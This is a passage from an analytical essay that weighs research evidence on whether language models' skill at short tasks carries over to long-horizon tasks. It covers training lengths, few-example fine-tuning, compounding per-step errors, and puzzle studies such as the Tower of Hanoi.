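A model that has a 90% chance of getting each step right will get every step right in about 35% of attempts at a ten-step task, but in only about one in 38,000 attempts at a hundred-step task. If it earns a reward only when every step is right, nearly all its attempts at the longer task score zero, so the training algorithm has almost no differences in score to learn from.

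*h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer problems, contains a proof about a simplified model of such training. In that model, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the number of steps if a developer trains directly on full-length problems and rewards only complete success. Training on short problems before longer ones, or rewarding each correct step, avoids the exponential growth.

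Cost can therefore grow linearly or exponentially, depending on how feedback arrives. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how algorithms assign credit to individual actions, rejects a universal multiplier that depends on length alone. The variance also depends on how the model's actions are related to one another, which attempts it happens to make, and the baseline against which the algorithm compares each reward. The value of b for MNIST therefore can't be assumed to apply to programming or research.

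Exponential growth mainly shows that one way of training on long tasks works badly, so it supports the long-training view less than it may seem to. Developers can avoid this exponential growth if they can start with short problems and the skill carries over to long ones.

### Longer tasks with the same rules

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. A large program needs more difficult design decisions than a small one, so a model's failure on it may have little to do with length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from these other difficulties by building tasks in which the decision rules and the reasoning stay the same while the number of actions needed for success increases.

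The team's tasks included Sudoku, where the number of empty cells sets the length; Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks aside to free a car; and web navigation. According to labindex, an online index of research papers, the team mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and checked its findings on a model with 4 billion.

Greater length alone made reinforcement learning unstable. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study by the paper-search service WisPaper, describes training that improved steadily on shorter puzzles but collapsed on longer ones. One cause was that longer puzzles required more correct actions in a row, so the model was less likely to find a complete solution by chance. Another was that when an attempt failed at the fiftieth action, the algorithm penalised all fifty, including the many correct ones.

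A collapse of this kind does not fit the formula a + b × h, because the formula gives a finite amount of training for every horizon h. A developer can't fix a collapsed training run just by running it for longer.

Kim and colleagues stabilised training by shortening the horizon in two ways. First, they let the model bundle several actions into a single decision, such as filling in three Sudoku cells at once. Bundles worked better when the model chose their size than when the size was fixed, according to WisPaper. Second, they set subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three block, and rewarded the model for reaching each one. Both methods also improved performance on long tasks.

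Models trained with these shorter horizons then did better on puzzles longer than any they had trained on. WisPaper gives the example of a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve puzzles with 45. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, agents could often handle longer tasks without additional training.

This is length transfer, and it fits the cheap-transfer view better than the long-training view. The evidence is weak, though, because 45 empty cells is only one and a half times as many as in the longest training puzzle. If errors at each cell were independent, a model that solved 90% of puzzles with 30 empty cells would solve about 85% of those with 45. This 85% is the compounding baseline, the success rate expected if every step succeeds independently with the accuracy measured on short tasks. A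 model can match it without having learned anything specific to long tasks. WisPaper attributes the transfer to accuracy on individual steps.

Sudoku also lacks most of the difficulties that make people doubt that short-task skill is enough. The grid always shows everything the player needs to know, so the puzzle requires almost no memory. The rules never change, and the goal is always clear. WisPaper notes that even in Sudoku, models that transferred well to longer puzzles struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique they had not practised. A real project that lasts months will almost certainly require some new techniques.

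The remedies also complicate the comparison. A model that fills three Sudoku cells at a time may need only 15 decisions to solve a puzzle with 45 empty cells. Developers can make similar changes in practical work, such as letting a model run a whole test suite with one command. This reduces the training that long tasks require on either view, but someone still has to find suitable subgoals and groups of steps, which is harder for a scientific project than for a Sudoku grid.

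### Training lengths in published work

Research published in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how long training episodes have become in practical tasks. Research teams measure length in different units, including tokens, hours and turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result).

Several teams now start training with short episodes and lengthen them as the model improves. The web-research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026) starts with a small allowance of tool calls, which grows to 75 turns. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, performance was at first close to that of a 25-turn run, then declined, even though the model kept improving on its training objective. Early in training, the model can't search reliably, so it uses most of a long allowance to continue attempts that have already gone wrong.

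A limit can also be too short. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compared limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for its search agent. Under the lower limit, many searches ended before the agent could answer. Its responses then became much shorter, it used its tools less, and its results got worse. Under the higher limit, it kept searching. This supports the long-training view, since the agent needed practice at something close to full length. But doubling the limit was enough, which is far less than the multipliers of a thousand or more in Cotra's medium and long ranges.

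In *Elastic Horizon*, a paper partly from Alibaba's Qwen business unit, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate simulated apps and call software functions under various turn limits, to find the point at which a higher limit stops helping. Success rose with the limit up to a threshold and then levelled off, while the computation required kept rising in proportion to the length of the attempts. They therefore adjusted the limit to follow the length of the agent's own successful attempts, which gave the best success rates in their comparison and cut the text processed per training step by up to 25%. These research experiments don't show how Alibaba trains the Qwen models it releases.

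The tasks stayed the same length, so this plateau is not evidence that long training is unnecessary. If nearly every task takes fewer than 30 turns, raising the limit from 30 to 50 allows the agent more unnecessary turns without training it on longer tasks.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) compare training lengths more directly in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out computing tasks by typing commands. The model learned by imitating a stronger model's attempts, which the researchers cut off at four different lengths. They then gave it eight tries at each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

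| Tokens kept from each attempt | Training time in hours | Successful tries | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in at least six of eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.17 | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8,192 | 21.65 | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12,288 | 35.44 | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16,384 | 50.81 | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Training took five times as long at the longest cutoff as at the shortest, although the longest kept at most four times as many tokens. The gains ended at about 12,000 tokens. Models trained on the shortest attempts tended to stop too early, and those trained on the longest tended to continue when little was left to do.

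The early gains suggest that the later parts of an attempt contain useful lessons, such as how to recover from a failed command. The plateau is harder to interpret. Dang and colleagues attribute it to the growing variety of situations late in an attempt, which makes them harder to learn from a fixed number of examples. If so, one could argue that the model had too few long examples. But the researchers got better results with less long material by training on the short beginnings first and then adding only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability. At the longest cutoff, this raised the number of successful tries from 110 to 126, and they still reached 122 with half of the long material and 23% less training time.

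In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an openly released model with 106 billion parameters on much longer tasks. The model had to reproduce the results of research papers, which can take it more than 12 hours. The starting model, already trained on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search, averaged about 115 turns per task and scored 38.63 out of 100 on PaperBench, where another model grades each reproduction against a detailed list of requirements.

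Liu and colleagues next trained the model to imitate thousands of long attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each piece. The average length of the model's own attempts rose to about 733 turns, and its score rose to 55.92. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 62.59, compared with 69.75 for Claude. Full attempts would have taken too long for this stage, so the researchers stopped each one at a time limit, for example two hours, and raised the limit in steps.

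In KLong, a model with strong short-task skills improved by 24 points after practice on long tasks. This is limited support for the long-training view, because the practice also taught the model a new kind of work, and it isn't clear how much of the gain came from length. Imitation also gives a model feedback on every action it copies, so a 12-hour attempt supplies thousands of data points, where Cotra's long-horizon calculation assumes one. By her measure, most of KLong's training had a short effective horizon, even though the tasks were very long.

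The small amount of training KLong needed also depended on its teacher, Claude. Thousands of examples were enough because Claude could already do the work, and KLong's training budget doesn't include the training that gave Claude that skill. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it has to get its first successful long attempts from people, reinforcement learning, or transfer.

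## Long reasoning obtained with little fine-tuning

In 2025, several research teams got language models to write thousands of tokens of careful reasoning after fine-tuning them on a thousand examples or fewer. These experiments resemble the observation the 2022 commenter proposed, unexpectedly easy generalisation from single reasoning steps to many. They are hard to interpret, though, because every team started with a model that had already been trained extensively.

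In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used chain-of-thought prompting, which places a few problems with step-by-step solutions before a new question. Large models then wrote out their own steps and answered more questions correctly, with no further training. These chains were mostly a few sentences long. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at much greater length before it answers. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its method, and other groups set out to reproduce the result.

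### Learning from a thousand solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. From these they chose 1,000 questions across about 50 fields, mainly hard ones with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct. They accepted the errors because they cared more about teaching the model to reason than about the answers.

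Training the model to imitate these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. The examples averaged about 4,700 tokens, and the trained model wrote about 7,000 tokens per AIME problem and 3,300 per MATH500 problem.

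In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems, with solutions from people and other models. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% and its MATH500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. The two teams' starting scores on AIME differ by ten points, probably because one team took a single answer per problem and the other averaged over 16. Differences of a few points on this test therefore mean little, but both teams' gains are much larger. The LIMO model also improved from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from a Chinese high-school competition, although its training examples contained no Chinese problems.

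Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five quality levels and trained a separate model on each level to see what the solutions contributed. The model trained on the tersest solutions averaged 230 tokens per response. The one trained on the best solutions averaged 5,290 tokens and scored about 15 points higher on AIME.

Neither experiment shows length transfer, because the training examples were about as long as the reasoning the models then produced. But the models needed only a thousand long examples, which is surprising because the long-training view implies they would need far more.

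Fine-tuning on so few examples still takes work, however, because the examples have to be chosen carefully. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, their model scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was not a clear improvement on the selected thousand and took over fifty times the computation. Ye and colleagues picked their 817 problems from tens of millions. Training their model on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions instead lowered its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%.

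Both teams also used stronger models to write solutions, so, as with KLong, the small numbers don't include the training of the teacher. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning on the same thousand questions with DeepSeek-R1's. With the better teacher, the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

### One problem, attempted a million times

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, not worked solutions to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Before this training, the model could already do most of the problem, and its answers varied mainly at the last step, calculating the cube root of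 2,048.

Training on the sail problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. When the team trained the model on only the final and hardest step of the sail problem, finding a cube root, the six-test average reached only 30.0%, so the model learned more from the full problem than from that step alone.

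Training on the sail problem alone still took many attempts. The model made 1,024 in every training step, and its average score peaked after 1,540 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts. Most of the improvement came early, and the model's MATH500 score was already 69.8% after roughly 61,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues say that using a single example saves no computation and may require more.

The experiment is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because the team limited responses to 3,072 tokens. Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem grew longer, but they eventually mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable.

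DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, is a better example of reasoning that grew long by itself. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but not length. The responses still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its earlier steps.

That took far more training than s1 did. Muennighoff and colleagues describe R1, the fuller system that DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero, as the product of reinforcement learning on millions of samples in several stages. R1-Zero's growth in length isn't length transfer either, because each longer response became training material and the model was therefore trained at every length it came to use.

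| Experiment | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Tokens per response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions | 26.7% to 50.0% | 84.0% to 92.6% | About 7,000 on AIME |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 solutions | 16.5% to 57.1% | 79.4% to 94.8% | About 5,300 with the best 500 solutions |
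| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem, about 1.6 million attempts | 6.7% to 15.4% | 36.0% to 72.8% | At most 3,072 |

### What the models had already read

A thousand examples may have been enough because the models had already been trained on long worked solutions. Pretraining data include textbooks, forums and lecture notes, and many developers add mid-training on selected material, such as mathematics and code, before fine-tuning. The Qwen model on which s1 and LIMO were built had also been instruction-tuned, and that training may well have included step-by-step solutions.

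To test how much the earlier training mattered, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 solutions. This older model has the same size and design, but its pretraining data were weaker, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. Because the examples were identical, the difference must come from what the two models had learned before fine-tuning.

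The single-example results vary in the same way. On Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised the six-test average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. *Primitives and Paths*, a 2026 paper on what fine-tuning can add to a model, summarises experiments that point to a likely reason. Models improved less under identical training if they lacked four habits: checking their work, backtracking, setting subgoals, and reasoning backwards from the goal. Further pretraining on text rich in these habits made the later gains much larger.

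The researchers behind these experiments largely accept this explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model already had the ability to reason after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that their examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the s1 experiment again, also concludes that the capability was latent in the pretrained model. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, at most a few millionths of the tokens in a pretraining run, so they are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from scratch.

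If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included millions of long solutions, its success does not show that skill at short problems extends to long ones. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Qwen's developers have not published the data. But pretraining on long solutions is still short-horizon training in Cotra's sense, so the results support the short-horizon path either way.

### Making old behaviour more frequent

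Fine-tuning may also have made good reasoning more frequent without giving the model new abilities. Researchers test for this by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Fine-tuning that raises the 2% to 60% greatly improves the single-attempt score but hardly changes pass@256. According to Wang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that models trained by reinforcement learning even fell gradually behind their own base models as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the training made solutions the models already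 produced often more likely, at the expense of rarer ones.

Results with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is correct, support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the small Qwen model for any answer the grading program could read, right or wrong, its MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 65.4%, four fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the sail problem. Replacing the correct answer with an absurd number that the model never guessed gave 64.4%. Even 20 steps of training that only encouraged more varied output gave 63.4%.

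Much of this improvement came from the model learning to finish its responses properly. Before training, it put a final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Fixing these faults is not the same as learning to reason for longer. Rewarding correct answers added about seven points on MATH500 and six on the six-test average, far less than the headline gain.

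Much of the gain is possible without training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model's solution to it in the instructions of a larger Qwen mathematics model, and its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised the score to 79.2%.

Supporters of the view that short-task skill extends to long tasks with little fine-tuning can reply that making a behaviour more frequent is exactly what long tasks require. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises success on a hundred-step task from about one attempt in 38,000 to 37% of attempts. A researcher who allowed 256 attempts would probably see no successes before the improvement and conclude afterwards that the model had gained a new ability, although it had only become more reliable at steps it already knew. Whether an improvement on long tasks counts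 as a new skill or a stronger old one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researcher allows.

If a base model's correct long solutions come from long solutions in its training data, then fine-tuning that makes them more frequent is still not evidence that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones. A method that only strengthens what a model can already produce will also have nothing to strengthen on projects that no version of the model has completed.

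### Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can sometimes do more than make models produce their old solutions more often. Its main example is a 2025 experiment in which researchers taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine the functions, and they used this ability in new settings.

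If that holds in general, it supports the view that skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little extra training, because a long task is largely a combination of short ones. But *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result in a similar test. Two models first learned by imitation to solve two types of artificial problem, with two to five steps per problem. One was also trained on problems that joined two short parts. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The model whose earlier training included two-part problems improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, even though it had every skill the parts required.

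*Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with the earlier experiment, which nobody has fully explained. The second model may have almost never solved a joined problem by chance, leaving almost no successes for the reward to reinforce. On either result, a few short combinations are enough to start training on longer ones. However, both models practised on problems of three to five parts, so their results concern how much training is needed at that length, not whether skill at shorter problems transfers to it.

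*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer. It joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.39% on the chains, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model the figures were 78.38% and 58.49%. The models rarely reached the correct final answer by luck, since only 0.43% of the responses examined did so after getting the intermediate answer wrong.

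Adding one problem to the chain is a short extrapolation, and better accuracy on each problem might explain the improvement. If the smaller model's chances of solving each of the three problems are independent, its improvement is equivalent to raising its success rate on each from about 74% to 89%. *Composition-RL* also found gains on standard tests, as one would expect if accuracy on each problem had improved. The *h1* paper, too, claims that training on chained problems teaches new skills.

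Most of these studies use artificial tasks because researchers can't easily say which skills an ordinary problem combines. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses operations on data structures because the skills involved are explicit and a program can check the results. According to its introduction, little is known about how reinforcement learning affects the ability to combine skills. The evidence so far suggests that this training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, but can extend its combinations of skills once it has begun to make them.

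### Whether more tokens mean a longer task

Spending 7,000 tokens on a problem does not make it a longer task. A language model can refer back to each token it writes, so a long chain of reasoning may replace one hard step with many easy ones, much as working through a sum on paper takes more writing but is easier than doing it in your head.

Some of the extra tokens don't help the model reach a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a second model on the same thousand examples but cut each one off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them. This model saw too few endings to learn when to stop. It wrote about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem, three times as many as the original model, and scored 30.0% instead of 50.0%. When the researchers sampled repeatedly from the original model and kept only answers under a given length, stricter limits gave better scores. They suspect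 that short responses tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and efforts to fix them.

Yet extra length does sometimes help. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a method they call budget forcing, which stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", is made to continue, rereads the question and finds the third. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. The benefit then levelled off, and blocking the ending too often could send the model into loops.

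A further comparison suggests that the long chains contain real dependent work. The team ran the original Qwen model up to 64 times on each problem and took its most common answer. Even so, it did not catch up with the fine-tuned model. Many separate short attempts were no substitute for one attempt whose later steps could build on the earlier ones and correct them. (The most common answer can be wrong when a rarer one is right, so this does not contradict the results on pass@k.)

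Long projects require noticing and repairing mistakes, so it is significant that a thousand examples could bring out this skill so reliably. But a mathematics problem or a Sudoku grid contains all the information the model needs, whereas an agent that builds software for a week has to find out what the software should do, keep track of its earlier decisions and deal with the consequences of actions it can't undo.

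Human working time conveys the size of these tasks better than token counts do. The AIME allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and harder olympiad problems can take a strong student an hour or more. For tasks of this length, a small amount of fine-tuning brought out long reasoning in a well-prepared model. This result was more likely if skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training than if it requires long training. The difference in likelihood is probably not large, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how much long reasoning the models had already been trained on.

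## Carrying out the same step many times

A hard mathematics problem tests knowledge and strategy as well as the ability to carry out many steps, so a higher score doesn't show which of these improved. To isolate the effect of length, some researchers give models a task that repeats one easy step they can already do. The researchers can then calculate what success rate to expect if length adds no difficulty of its own.

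### The compounding baseline

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that p stays the same throughout, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then

success rate = pⁿ

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model reaches that rate:

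n = ln s / ln p

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate doubles that length, but the improvement is hard to see on a short test. On 100 single-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy makes one mistake on average and a model with 99.9% accuracy usually makes none. The second model can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same 50% success rate, without having learned anything specific to long tasks.

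Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that the length of tasks models complete can grow exponentially even as gains on short tests shrink. In METR's early measurements, that length doubled every seven months. To keep that pace under the formula, a model that starts at 99% accuracy per step needs to reach only 99.5% after seven months and 99.75% after fourteen.

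### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. To measure execution, meaning carrying out steps that somebody has already chosen, they supplied both the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total.

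The test covered seven openly released models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors for even the best model, Qwen3-32B. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have dropped below half until turn 69. An accuracy of 97% could also look nearly perfect in a sample of 100 runs, but even then the drop would not have come until turn 23.

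Sinha and colleagues also checked each new total against the model's own previous total, so that an earlier mistake did not count again. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the run went on. The assumption that p stays constant therefore did not hold for real models, and they fell below the baseline.

The models had trouble keeping the total up to date. They stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, they slowly got worse, though less than on the full task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models can maintain a counter that goes up by one each turn under conditions where they fail to maintain a running sum. The decline therefore depends on how much work each update takes as well as on the number of turns.

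Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. This fits the view that skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little extra training, because the developers had presumably not trained the larger models on longer sums.

### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

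Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

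Model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

Thinking before answering helped models overcome the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The training may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have benefited because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Models that did not think also improved when they saw only the last few turns. This suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but would fail on a project where early decisions still matter later.

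Thinking does not always remove the effect of earlier errors. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%, even when the model correctly recognised them as wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors can mislead models even on problems where they were at first confident. Its evidence comes mainly from GPT-4.1 and two small Gemma2 models, and is much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The running sum may have given a more favourable result because a wrong total leaves the next addition as easy as before, whereas a failed solution suggests a wrong method.

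Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The team gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. Among the thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

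Probably no one trained GPT-5 to add up thousands of dictionary entries, so this result also supports the view that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones with little extra training. The support is moderate, because the reinforcement learning that taught these models to think gave them practice at reasoning over thousands of tokens. They may have learned to keep track of intermediate results from that practice.

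### Whether errors must accumulate

In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called models of this type "doomed" on one of his slides. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004% of the time. If the argument were right, neither practice on long tasks nor skill at short ones could make a model reliable over long outputs unless its error rate per token became extremely small.

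The argument assumes that no mistake can be undone. Suppose instead that a model makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors before they do harm. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The success rate still falls exponentially with length, but a tenth as fast.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also questions the assumption that every token is equally risky. It divides an output into k key tokens, which determine whether the whole stays coherent, and the remaining n − k, which rarely matter:

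success rate ≈ (1 − error rate at key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate elsewhere)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a hypothetical example, an output of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and every other token has an error rate of one in a million. The output would succeed about 36% of the time, whereas a 1% error rate on every token would make success practically impossible. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the output, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length.

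Models can correct their mistakes, but not reliably. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that fix an error when it appears to be someone else's but miss the same error in their own output. It reports that adding the word "Wait", as in budget forcing, removes 89.3% of this blind spot. But Chen and colleagues point to a widely cited finding that models that check their reasoning without an outside signal don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and they rarely recovered after an error.

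The accumulation argument therefore doesn't prove that long outputs are impossible. It still fairly describes models that don't repair their errors, though some of them do worse than it predicts.

### The collapse on long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested thinking models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move.

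Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the compounding baseline predicts 66% for eight disks, which take 255 moves. But with eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, models also began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

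Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. Some models stopped listing moves and explained that the answer would otherwise be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, several models wrote one that worked for 15 disks, though he ran few trials. He also noticed that some larger instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them.

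In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and answered the objection about output length. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could reach its output limit. Lawsen calculated that the limits allowed for about 12 disks and conceded that most models collapsed before nine. He attributed this to models stopping before they reached the limit, but that wouldn't explain an error around move 40.

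Accumulating errors don't explain the collapse either. Under the baseline, a model should do equally well on the first 50 moves however many follow. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Something about the longer task made it worse from early on. This is more likely if the long-training view is right. However, the evidence comes from early-2025 models, and developers had little reason to train them to write out hundreds of nearly identical moves.

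The programs show that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out themselves, because a computer would run the steps. Writing a program turns a long task into a short one, which is extremely useful in practice, but many long projects have no program that completes them.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call covered one move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the new position. The software then passed both to the next call.

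For every move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because the model had often become confused when it wrote them. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

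If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct, roughly what the team found for short answers, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero with k = 1, which means no real vote. It is about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a small lead is enough to make even very long tasks reliable.

Voting works this well only if separate answers rarely share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. Voting helped very little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum, probably in part because every vote was based on the same history, including its errors.

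This result shows that skill at short tasks can be enough to complete an extremely long one, without any training on long tasks. But each call to the model covered at most one move. People had worked out how to divide the task, software kept track of the state, and the instructions included the strategy. The experiment therefore supports the view that short-task skill extends to long tasks with little extra effort when someone can divide the work this way, but it doesn't show whether a model can divide the work itself.

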